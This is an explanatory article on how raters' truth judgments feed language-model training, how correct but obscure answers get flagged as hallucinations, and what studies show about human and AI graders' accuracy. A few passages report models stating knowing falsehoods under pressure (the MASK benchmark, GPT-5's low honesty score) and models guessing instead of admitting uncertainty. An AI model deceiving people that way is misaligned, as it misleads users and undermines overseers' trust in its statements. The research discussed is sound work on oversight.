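# Factuality feedback from annotators who know less than the model

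## How human judgments of truth are used to train language models

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Companies that turn these models into assistants pay people to judge the answers, including whether they are true, and use the judgments as training data. The companies call these people annotators, labelers or tutors, though the plainest word is "rater".

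Training on human judgments of truth works as long as the rater can tell a true answer from a false one, which is often easy. But a model trains on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, so it may have learned facts about a rare disease or a minor railway line that the rater doesn't know. The rater may then mistake a correct answer for a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. This error is called a false alarm, and because the rater's judgment is used in training, it can make the model less likely to give the correct answer.

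### Pretraining and the three routes after it

The first stage of training, pretraining, does not use raters. A developer runs a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. The model learns facts because they help it predict text. It also learns misconceptions that people repeat often enough, because the procedure favors likely text and has no separate test for truth.

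Human judgment enters afterwards. The best-known recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The recipe uses human judgment in three ways.

The simplest method is demonstration. Raters wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to reproduce them by training on about 13,000 examples. Nobody marked the answers true or false, so the model copies whatever the raters believed, which causes its own problems when a rater knows more or less than the model.

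In the comparison method, raters judge the model's own answers. Each rater ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. The rankings, on about 33,000 prompts, were used to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how well raters would like that answer. Other projects collect a score or a true/false mark for each answer instead of a ranking.

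The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, this step used 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward can also come from an automatic check, such as whether code runs or whether an answer matches a key. The human judgment then comes from whoever wrote the test or the key.

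### From the rater's screen to the model

Suppose a user asks who designed a small provincial railway station, and the architect was a local man hardly anyone remembers. The model produces four answers: one names him, one names a famous architect of the period who had nothing to do with the station, one is vague, and one is "I don't know."

The rater sees the question, the four texts and a form. InstructGPT's form had a quality score from 1 to 7 and a column of yes/no boxes, including one labeled "Hallucination". The rater has heard of the famous architect but not the local one, so they tick that box for the correct answer and rank it last. The instructions do little to prevent this mistake. For their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told raters that a truthful answer avoids "information with questionable authenticity", and a true but unfamiliar name looks questionable to a rater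 who cannot check it. When collecting the training data, they told raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness, so the rankings did not measure truthfulness alone.

The reward model trains on the ranking, not on the tick. Four ranked answers make six pairs, and the correct answer loses all three of the pairs in which it appears. For each pair the training procedure computes

loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

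where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The loss is large when the rejected answer has the higher score. Each training step reduces it by moving the famous name up and the local name down. The gap between two scores has a definite meaning: it is the log odds that a rater will prefer one answer to the other. If raters pick the famous name in 73% of such comparisons, the best-fitting gap is 1, because σ(1) is about 0.73.

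Reinforcement learning turns that gap into behavior. Leaving out an optional term that preserves the model's general skills, the procedure maximizes the average, over the model's answers, of

r(answer) − β · log( π(answer) / π₀(answer) )

Here π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the earlier model. The solution multiplies each old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose the earlier model named the local architect in 60% of its attempts and the famous one in 20%, and β = 0.5. A reward gap of 1 in favor of the famous architect then shifts the odds by a factor of e², about 7.4, from three to one in favor of the right name to roughly two and a half to one against it.

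In practice, a single ranking has little effect on a reward model fitted to tens of thousands of prompts, and the station question may never come up during reinforcement learning. But the reward model does pick up patterns that recur across rankings. If raters mark down unfamiliar names in many subjects, it can learn to give answers with unfamiliar names low scores, including on questions no rater has seen. Reward models are also imprecise. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, theirs predicted the preferences of their own raters about 72% of the time, roughly as often as the raters agreed with one another.

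Feedback from non-specialists does not always make a model less truthful. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, it made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters can check a summary against the source on their screen, though, while the station question comes with no source to check.

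### Factuality and honesty

A statement is factual if it is true, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football linesman who believes in a bribe he only imagined. He is honest, but his call is not factual.

The hard part with a language model is finding out what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used a set of neutral questions to establish the model's belief, defined as an answer that stayed consistent when nothing pushed the model to deceive. A separate prompt then pressured the model to state something false. The benchmark measured accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the truth, and honesty by comparing the pressured answer with the neutral one. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation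 of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). These were models of early 2025, but newer work also shows that a model can score high on factuality and low on honesty. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for use by Dutch government bodies, found a weak positive link between the two overall, but GPT-5 had the highest factuality score and the lowest honesty score of all the models tested.

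A rater sees only the model's statement, not what the model believes. Ouyang and colleagues could not infer the beliefs of what they called "a big black box", so they measured truthfulness instead of honesty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), however, states that researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internals what it assesses as true. Where they cannot, it treats honesty as "operationally undefined".

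For the railway station, and a rater who is sure that the famous architect built it, the possibilities are these:

| Model takes to be true | Model states | Factual? | Honest? | Rater's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local architect | Local architect | Yes | Yes | False |
| Local architect | Famous architect | No | No | True |
| Famous architect | Famous architect | No | Yes | True |
| Famous architect | Local architect | Yes | No | False |

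The mark depends only on the second column. This rater gives a knowing falsehood the same credit as an honest mistake, and gives no credit to the only answer that is both true and honest.

### Who the raters are

Crowd workers pick up small paid tasks on open online platforms and may never see the same project twice. General contractors stay longer, usually through an outsourcing firm or a freelance site, and get some training. InstructGPT's raters were about 40 contractors hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. OpenAI chose people who agreed with its researchers about sensitive speech and how to rank answers, handled delicate prompts well, and felt able to judge what was sensitive for a range of groups. It did not select for subject knowledge. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*,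 Google's chatbot Bard, which became Gemini, relied on thousands of contractors at Appen and Accenture, some of whom earned as little as $14 an hour to review answers very quickly.

Credentialed experts are doctors, lawyers, engineers and others whom a company hires for their knowledge. The last group is AI graders, language models that do the rater's job, often using web search. Anthropic's Constitutional AI project already took more than half of its comparisons from a model in 2022, though those comparisons concerned harmfulness, not truth. Each group's factual accuracy varies greatly with the task.

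### The Gemini contractor rule

Raters at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, assessed Gemini's answers for truthfulness, among other things. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quoted a change to their internal guidelines, which TechCrunch had seen. The old instruction to raters without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" for a prompt was to "please skip this task." The new text read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were instead to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the field.

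Contractors could no longer skip a task unless the prompt or answer was missing a large part of its content, or the content was harmful and needed special consent forms. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gave the example of a niche cardiology question, which a contractor with no scientific background could previously have skipped. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

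Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and that it pools them to measure how well its systems perform. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because Google was asking raters to rate only what they understood.

That last point is partly fair. A rater who knows no cardiology can still see that a table has broken, and a note admitting ignorance is useful if someone later acts on it. The word "directly" is harder to interpret. It could mean that the company uses ratings only to measure its models, or that it trains a reward model on them, so that they affect the language model only indirectly. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, a collection of the company's disclosures, shows that the later Gemini 2.5 did train on human preference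 data and with "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback". It does not link that data to GlobalLogic's raters. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025), published two months after the rule change, reports a union complaint that put the GlobalLogic group at around 1,800 people and described their work as "rating, labeling and training". Even ratings used only for measurement can shape a model if the company uses them to decide which version to release.

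### From generalists to specialists

Since then, spending has shifted toward annotators with credentials. The sharpest change came in September 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which laid off nearly 500 people, a third of its data annotation team, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). xAI told staff in an email that it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). At about the same time, it announced that it would increase its specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as science, finance and medicine. It may not have reached that target. Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, reported a halt to that hiring in June 2026, though the evidence for the halt is weaker than for the layoffs.

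The trade has grown elsewhere. Mercor, a startup that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). By October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Such rates are not typical. Mercor's figures average more than $130 per contractor per day, or about three hours' work at the $45 an hour offered to copywriters in one advertisement. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

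Nobody outside the companies can say what share of factual judgments now comes from specialists. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of AI developers' openness, includes questions on where a developer's human-made data comes from and what instructions the workers receive. Google scored zero on both, and cited safety and security for not naming its sources. The evidence for the shift to specialists is therefore about hiring, and doesn't show who gets which question. A lawyer rating an answer about heart valves is effectively a generalist, and the old Gemini guideline at least gave that lawyer a way to pass the question on.

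The work has changed along with the people who do it. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese-language report, follows a former journalist into a Mercor project where several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers, and then long lists of criteria for what made an answer ideal. A single task took hours. According to the report, the demand for this work comes from a worry in the industry that chatbots trained on ratings had learned to sound clever without becoming reliable enough to use. With a list of criteria, an AI grader can apply an expert's knowledge to thousands of answers that the expert never reads. But the list covers only what the expert knew and thought of when writing it, so the model may get no credit for other correct points.

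## What counts as a correct answer wrongly marked as a hallucination

To count false alarms, a researcher has to compare the rater's mark with whether the answer is true, information the training procedure never receives.

| | Rater passes the answer | Rater flags it as a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is true | Correct pass | False alarm |
| Answer is false | Missed error | Correct flag |

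Researchers don't agree on a name for the top-right cell. In work on hallucination detectors, it is a false positive, because the detector has reported a falsehood where there is none. Researchers who study the checks used to reward models call it a false negative. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of faulty reward checks, uses that term for rejecting a correct response. The term "false alarm" avoids the confusion.

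The rows of the table depend on whether a statement is true, but not everyone defines hallucination that way. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input. On that definition, a model that repeats an error from its training data has not hallucinated, and a hallucinated statement can turn out to be factual. The definition helps engineers who want to know where an error came from, but a rater can't look through the training data. A plain "I don't know" fits neither row, since it makes no claim about the subject. The guidelines for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a hallucination-detection competition, classed even a wrong answer as an error and not a hallucination if it came with an admission of uncertainty.

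### Four reasons for a flag

The rater in the railway station example believes the opposite of the truth. A different rater might have no opinion, search for the local architect's name, and flag the answer because they find no source. With another ten minutes or access to a local archive, they might have found one.

A rater can also find an outdated source. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, give the example of a 2023 test set whose answer key lists China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong. They took questions with changing answers from five popular test sets and compared the keys with what they found online in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the keys' answers to these questions were out of date. Models gave up-to-date answers that would be marked wrong on 8% to 24% of these questions, depending on the model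 and the test set. These figures are approximate because the researchers' own search was right only about 90% of the time. An answer key can also be wrong from the start, or too narrow. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes ambiguous questions with only one accepted answer, and automatic graders that reject "4.00" when the key has "4".

The last reason is a rule that counts unsupported claims as false. In *VetScore* (2026), a project on veterinary questions, raters compared claims with excerpts from cited sources. Their instructions read: "Do not judge whether the claim is factually correct in general." A true claim that the excerpts didn't support got a "No". That was sensible for a study of citations, and it becomes a problem only if someone later reads "No" as "false". The guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a paper on image descriptions,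 treat "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination when the photograph shows a generic tropical beach, even if it was taken in Thailand.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, applied a similar rule when looking for factual errors. Their AI grader, which could search the web, labeled names, dates and citations as "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information", and they counted the last two as hallucinated. A real person who left little trace online would therefore be counted as hallucinated.

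Each reason needs a different remedy. A better-informed rater corrects a mistaken belief, a longer search may turn up the missing source, and someone can update an old answer key. But expertise doesn't help when the rule is the reason, because an expert who follows it flags the same true claims as a novice.

### Reference support and factual correctness

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put this last problem into exact terms. They studied short factual questions that come with an answer key, and defined two rules for flagging an answer. If R is the key and c is any single claim in the answer, the rules are:

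Reference support: flag if, for some c, R does not support c.

Factual correctness: flag if, for some c, R contradicts c, or c is a specific, checkable detail that is false.

The difference is between a claim that the key fails to support and one that it contradicts. One of the study's questions asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the key is the single word "Melbourne". That word does not support the claim that Melbourne is the capital of the state of Victoria, but it doesn't contradict it either. The rules agree on three possible answers and part on the fourth:

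| Answer | Reference support | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | Pass | Pass |
| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | Flag | Flag |
| Sydney | Flag | Flag |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | Flag | Pass |

A grader who uses the support rule to measure truth will wrongly mark a correct answer as a hallucination whenever it includes a true detail that the answer key lacks, and chatbots often add such details.

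The correctness rule still depends on the key being right. It flags anything that contradicts R, even if R is wrong, so "India" would fail here too. The rule removes false alarms caused by a short answer key, but not those caused by a mistaken or outdated one.

### Seven AI graders and 900 answers

To measure how much the choice of rule matters, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three public test sets, TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA. Three small open models answered each question, giving 900 answers. One person labeled them all by the correctness rule, using the answer key first and then Wikipedia or a web search if the key did not settle a detail. This person passed 499 answers and flagged 401. The researchers treated these judgments as the truth, or gold labels. A second person independently labeled 300 of the answers and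 agreed with the first on 90% of them.

Seven AI graders then judged the same 900 pairs. The support prompt told them to flag any claim "not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer" and to use no outside knowledge. The correctness prompt told them that absence from the key is not contradiction, and to flag only contradictions and specific false details. Added up over the three answering models, the errors were:

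| AI grader | False alarms, support prompt | False alarms, correctness prompt | Missed errors, support prompt | Missed errors, correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 76 | 4 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 | 95 | 48 | 122 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 58 | 15 | 66 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 26 | 108 | 260 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 | 51 | 61 | 136 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 | 65 | 50 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 54 | 43 | 58 |

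With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the answers that the human had passed and missed only 1% of those the human had flagged. In most of these 381 false alarms, the grader followed the prompt, but the prompt was the wrong one for measuring truth. With the correctness prompt, the false alarm rate fell to 15%.

The two most capable graders, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, had the most and the fewest false alarms, respectively, under the same support prompt, so a more capable grader does not necessarily raise fewer false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues did not establish why the two differed. Perhaps Claude Opus 4.7 took the instruction less literally and accepted harmless additions.

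With the correctness prompt, false alarms fell from 1,567 to 425, but missed errors rose for every grader, from 329 to 779 in total. This is probably because a grader using the support rule can catch an invented detail by seeing that it isn't in the key, while a grader using the correctness rule has to recognize that the detail is false. Llama-3-8B, one of the weakest graders, accepted 260 of the 401 false answers, even though it had applied the correctness rule properly in six simple test cases.

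The correctness prompt was longer and more structured than the support prompt, which might have explained the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a short and a structured version of each rule and ran all four prompts with GPT-5-mini. The two support prompts flagged 53% and 64% of the answers that the human had passed, while the two correctness prompts flagged 12% and 11%. The improvement came from the rule, and the format had little effect under the correctness rule.

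They also tested whether the added details caused the false alarms. They took 140 answers that both humans had passed and had another model cut them down to the core answer without changing the remaining words. A human check left 138 pairs. GPT-5-mini, using the support prompt, flagged 53% of the full answers but only 23% of the shortened ones. The Yarra answer passed once the remark about Victoria was removed. So additions cause more than half of these false alarms, but not all.

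False alarms of this kind depend on what is in the answer, so they are systematic errors that a model can learn to predict during training. It is harder to say how large the problem is elsewhere, because the study used small answering models and very short answer keys, and 29% of the answers hit a length limit and stopped mid-text. On those answers, the graders using the correctness prompt agreed less with the human. The human labels also contain errors.

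### A lucky guess, a contested fact and a claim nobody can check

Suppose a model has no information about when the station opened, guesses 1887, and is right. If the rater flags the date, the flag counts as a false alarm, because the table classifies statements only by whether they are true. But the model did not know the date. *Defining Knowledge* (2024), which applies philosophers' theories of knowledge to language models, cites Robert Nozick's view that a lucky guess isn't knowledge because nothing justifies it.

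The same problem arises when a model gives reasons. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes a model that recommended a change to a computer program. The change made the program faster, but not for the reason the model gave. *Checking the Checkers* treats the marking of such cases as a choice, and counts passing a right answer with flawed steps as an error if the reward should reflect valid reasoning. A bare date has no steps to inspect, so it can only be marked on whether it is true.

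Flagging a lucky guess as a hallucination doesn't punish knowledge, so the number of false alarms is only an upper limit on how often raters did so. Flagging lucky guesses might even be useful, since Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models make things up because training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

Contested claims are harder to place in the table. Economists disagree about whether minimum wages reduce employment, so a flat statement either way has no clear row. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards of truthfulness, suggests penalizing a flat statement as overconfident and allowing one that mentions the disagreement. Under that standard, a flag on the flat statement is an objection to the model's confidence, and calling it a false alarm would assume that the question is settled. Bang and colleagues are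 more lenient, and do not count a controversial statement as a hallucination if the training data contains evidence for it.

Some disputes are only about wording. For example, "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true by height but not by volume. *Truthful AI* proposes scoring each reading of such a claim separately and giving more weight to the one a listener is more likely to have in mind.

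Finally, a claim can be true although nobody can check it. Suppose the only record of the local architect was a parish newsletter that was online when the developer collected the training data but has since disappeared. If the model names him correctly and the rater flags the name, no study will count the false alarm, because nobody can produce the gold label. Valjakka and colleagues' protocol would accept the name because nothing shows it to be false, while Obeso and colleagues' protocol would count it as hallucinated. Published false-alarm rates cover only answers that someone managed to check, and they are probably too low if raters are most suspicious of the answers that are hardest to check.

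### Flagging what nobody can check

There is a good argument for flagging such claims anyway. An invented citation and a real but obscure one look the same to a rater, so giving a model credit for both would do little to discourage it from inventing citations. According to *Truthful AI*, evaluators who understand a subject less well than the system must either penalize claims they cannot verify or assume those claims are correct, and assuming so lets the system "lie freely". Users often can't check a claim any better than the rater can, and someone who can't trace a drug dose to any source would be unwise to rely on it, even if it is right. In some tasks, support is also what the user wants. Valjakka and colleagues don't object to the support rule for summaries or for answers based on retrieved documents.

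But penalizing these claims deprives users of whatever the system understands better than its evaluators do. Raters can still be suspicious of a claim without recording it as false, because a form can have separate boxes for "I know this is wrong" and "I couldn't confirm this." In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked raters whether each claim was correct, incorrect or unclear, and separately whether the source text supported it. The answers can differ a good deal. One model, trained with a method that limits what it can learn from any single document, averaged 0.43 for truth but only 0.32 for support on its better articles. Judged by support alone, it would have looked less truthful than the raters thought it was.

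This only helps if the training data keeps the distinction. In *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of whether generated text stays faithful to its sources, raters labeled refuted claims separately from claims with insufficient evidence. The researchers then merged the two labels into "Not Fully Supported". That suited their purpose, but anyone who trained a model for truthfulness on the merged label could not tell a refuted claim from an unconfirmed one.

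*Truthful AI* also recommends treating many judgments as provisional and, where possible, reversing a penalty if the claim turns out to be true. This is easier in a public complaints process than in a training run, where the penalty has already changed the model by the time anyone discovers the claim was true.

The reply seems right about what raters should record, but it does not settle what reward an unconfirmed claim should get. The training procedure has to assign some number, and a sensible one depends on how often such claims are true, and so partly on how good the model is.

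### Why flags become less reliable as models improve

Suppose raters flag 20% of true answers and 80% of false ones, and keep doing so whichever model they are rating. If the model is right with probability p, the share of flags that are false alarms is

0.2p / ( 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) )

For 1,000 answers, this gives:

| Model is right | True answers flagged | False answers flagged | Share of flags that are false alarms |
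|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 120 of 600 | 320 of 400 | 27% |
| 80% of the time | 160 of 800 | 160 of 200 | 50% |
| 95% of the time | 190 of 950 | 40 of 50 | 83% |

The raters are equally careful in every row. As the model improves, they see more true answers that they could flag by mistake and fewer false ones to catch. A developer who treats each flag as a proven hallucination would be right about three times in four with the weakest model, but only about one time in six with the strongest.

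Even then, the flags carry some information. With the strongest model, a flag raises the chance that an answer is false from 5% to 17%. That is enough to justify checking the answer again, but not training the model as though the answer were false.

The assumed rates are not far from those of a real grader. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in passages paraphrased from Wikipedia, their AI grader caught 81% of the errors and flagged 16% of the unaltered details. At those rates, 23% of flags would be false alarms if 60% of the details were correct, and 79% would be if 95% were correct. Human raters may have different error rates. Their rates may also change as models improve, because a better model may give more obscure true answers, which raters would presumably flag more often.

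The arithmetic also makes it risky to compare graders by how often their verdicts are right. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested two AI graders by using each to train a separate model to write code. The paper notes that the precision of a grader's passes, meaning the share that are correct, depends on how common correct answers are. A difference in precision between the two graders can therefore partly reflect the models they were grading.

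In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine questions from three test sets on which a grader had marked every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as wrong. Of 152 such cases, the physicists blamed the model for four and the grader, the question or the answer key for the other 148. In one, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the key gave √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grading program gave no credit. After the physicists removed flawed questions and corrected the grading, the model scored between 90% and 95% on the three sets. Some of the 148 were not strictly false alarms, because the question was too ambiguous to have one right answer. The proportion of false alarms would probably be lower among flags in general, because the physicists looked only at questions that the model had apparently failed every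 time, where a faulty key is especially likely.

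## How accurate human raters are when they check facts

People who check a chatbot's statements one at a time, with internet access, judge about three in four correctly. The most detailed evidence is from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper in which crowd workers checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. A single rater was right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote 80.6%, and an AI grader with web search 87.7%.

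These percentages count false alarms and missed errors together, so they don't show how often raters flag a true answer.

### 1,918 sentences from Gemini

The sentences came from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, when Google still called the chatbot Bard. In one example, a user asks why some lakes are green. The answer explains that phosphorus and nitrogen drive algae growth, and the rater has to judge the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae."

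A separate group trained in fact-checking supplied the gold labels. Three of them marked each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority vote set the label. The researchers dropped any sentence that at least one of the three thought contained nothing to check.

The crowd workers came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Jain and colleagues screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. In the first round, 475 people took a short tutorial, passed a quiz and researched each sentence online. They rated about 25 sentences an hour. They were to rate a sentence as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate.

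The AI grader was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by skilled raters. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each, picked out quotations, explained what each one showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded the attempts with formatting errors, which left about 33 on average. They then took the most common verdict. The grader's 87.7% therefore also comes from a vote, with about six times as many votes as the human one.

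In a talk on the project, *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers called this a sandwich because the raters are weaker fact-checkers than the AI, and the AI is weaker than experts. The setup imitates the situation of a developer whose raters know less than the model, but it includes experts who can score the result.

### Why voting helped so little

Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. If the raters' mistakes had been independent of one another, a vote would have removed most of them. With five raters who are each right with probability p = 0.751, the majority is right with probability

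10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.90

The actual figure was 80.6%, though the paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same round without explaining the difference. Both are well short of 90%. Ties account for some of the gap, because the researchers scored a tied vote as "inaccurate" whatever the truth was. The rest of the gap suggests that raters tended to misjudge the same sentences.

A later round showed the same pattern. Single raters were right 82.7% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of three such raters would be right 92% of the time, but the actual vote, with an average of 3.6 ratings per sentence, was right only 85.8% of the time.

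These errors are systematic, so a developer can't average them out by collecting more ratings, as they could with random mistakes. If most people misjudge a particular kind of sentence, more ratings only make the wrong label look more certain.

### Sending the AI's uncertain cases to people

The AI grader was better overall, but not in every case. Jain and colleagues measured its confidence in a verdict as the share of its attempts that reached that verdict. If 30 of 33 attempts end in "accurate", the confidence is 91%. This measure predicted fairly well how often the grader was right.

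The researchers then divided the work. Where confidence was above 62%, they kept the AI's verdict. At or below 62%, they used the majority vote of the human raters instead. That sent 280 sentences to people. The accuracy of each side on the two groups of sentences was as follows (the right-hand column is calculated from the overall figures):

| | 280 low-confidence sentences | Other 1,638 sentences |
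|---|---|---|
| AI grader | 60.5% | About 92% |
| Majority of human raters | 71.3% | About 82% |

People also found the low-confidence sentences harder, but their accuracy fell much less than the AI's. On those 280 sentences, they gave about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI, which raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

The gain is small but statistically significant. It is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result. The method also needs the grader's confidence to reflect its accuracy. If a grader is confidently wrong about obscure facts, the method will not send those sentences to a person.

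### Showing the evidence without the verdict

The next step was to help people check the sentences they received. This is difficult when the only help available is an AI that checks those sentences less accurately than they do. Its searches might still find something useful, or its conclusions might mislead them.

To find out, Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions, each with its own group of about 72 people. One group worked unaided. Eight groups saw different parts of the AI's report: the search results, the evidence (quotations copied word for word from web pages, with links), the reasoning, the judgments of what was accurate, and the AI's confidence. The last group saw a simple form of debate, with one full report concluding that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. The researchers warned everyone who received help that it could be misleading.

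For single raters on the 280 sentences, accuracy in three of the conditions was:

| Help shown | All 280 sentences | Where the AI's verdict was right | Where the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The 45%, which is calculated from the other figures in its row, shows that people followed the AI's conclusions when they saw them. This helped a great deal when the AI was right and did about as much harm, per sentence, when it was wrong. Showing the AI's confidence score as well did not fix the problem.

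People who saw only search results and quotations had to reach their own conclusions. They did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. One likely reason is that the AI sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right page, and the quotation was still useful to someone who had not seen that conclusion.

Search results without selected quotations made little difference, at 68.7%. With debate, raters scored 64.9%, slightly worse than with no help, though the difference could be due to chance. They may have ignored the debate because it had twice as much text as the next longest form of help. The researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

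The case for showing evidence alone is decent but not strong. Evidence alone was the only form of help that significantly beat no help (p = 0.023). But the researchers compared nine forms of help with the unaided group, and if all nine were useless, there would still be roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one passing the usual 0.05 cutoff. Evidence alone also did not significantly beat six of the other eight forms.

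In a separate test, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided accuracy rose from 67.3% to 68.9%, which was not a significant increase, so lack of effort probably explains few of the errors. Among people offered this bonus, those shown evidence were no longer significantly more accurate than those without help (72.4% against 68.9%).

### Why the help stopped working

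In a further round, 264 people rated the 280 uncertain sentences with the search results and evidence available to them. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of these sentences. Combined with the AI's verdicts on the rest, this gave 91.3% accuracy for the whole set, the highest in the study, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help.

However, the two groups differed in experience as well as in the help they received. The 89.3% figure comes from the first round, when the task was new. The 91.3% figure comes from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of those raters had practice.

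Most of the improvement that seemed to come from evidence may have come from practice. In the last round, unaided raters from the same pool scored 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 uncertain sentences, single unaided raters scored 74.1%, close to the 75.1% that single raters with evidence had scored in the round that produced the 91.3%.

With these more experienced raters, the combined accuracy of people and AI was 90.3% when raters had no help, 90.5% when they saw evidence, and 88.9% when they saw the AI's full report, including its judgments and confidence. On the uncertain sentences, the full report reduced a single rater's accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

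A practiced rater can presumably find the relevant pages without the AI, so a list of quotations adds little. But the AI's verdict is still wrong on four in ten of these sentences, and a better rater has more correct judgments to lose by following it. The researchers attribute the improvement to practice. Some of the raters had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks, and less able raters may have stopped coming back.

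Companies that train models tend to use the same raters for months, so the last round probably reflects their situation better than the earlier ones do. Its results give them little reason to expect an AI assistant to fix their raters' mistakes. Members of the team have since left Google DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit with an initial grant of $11 million. It will spend its first six months trying to combine people and AI into better judges.

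### OpenAI's check of its grader for GPT-5

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report for the model, describes using an AI grader with web access to find factual errors in GPT-5's answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. To check the grader, people independently judged the claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75% of them. The disagreement on the rest doesn't show whether the people or the grader were wrong.

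OpenAI then reviewed the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans", which it took as a reason to trust the grader. One of its main results, that the reasoning version of GPT-5 made false claims 65% less often than its predecessor, OpenAI o3, depends on the grader's accuracy.

The inspection is evidence that people miss errors, but it provides much less evidence about false alarms, where people flag correct claims. Any false alarms would be among the claims that people flagged and the grader passed, and OpenAI gives no count of them.

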